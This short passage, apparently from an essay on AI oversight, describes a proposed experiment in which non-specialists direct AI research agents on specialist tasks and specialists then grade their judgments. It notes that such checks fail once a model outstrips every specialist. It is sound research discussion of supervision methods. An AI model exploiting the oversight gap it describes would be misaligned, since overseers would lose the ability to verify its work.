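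Researchers can begin to test how well directors cope with this while mistakes are still harmless. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that only specialists can judge. Non-specialists could direct AI research agents on these tasks, using different methods of supervision, and specialists could then check their judgments. The experiment would show which methods help people judge work beyond their own knowledge. However, it requires a specialist who knows the answer. If a model is more capable than every specialist, a company might learn whether the director was right only by deploying the model.
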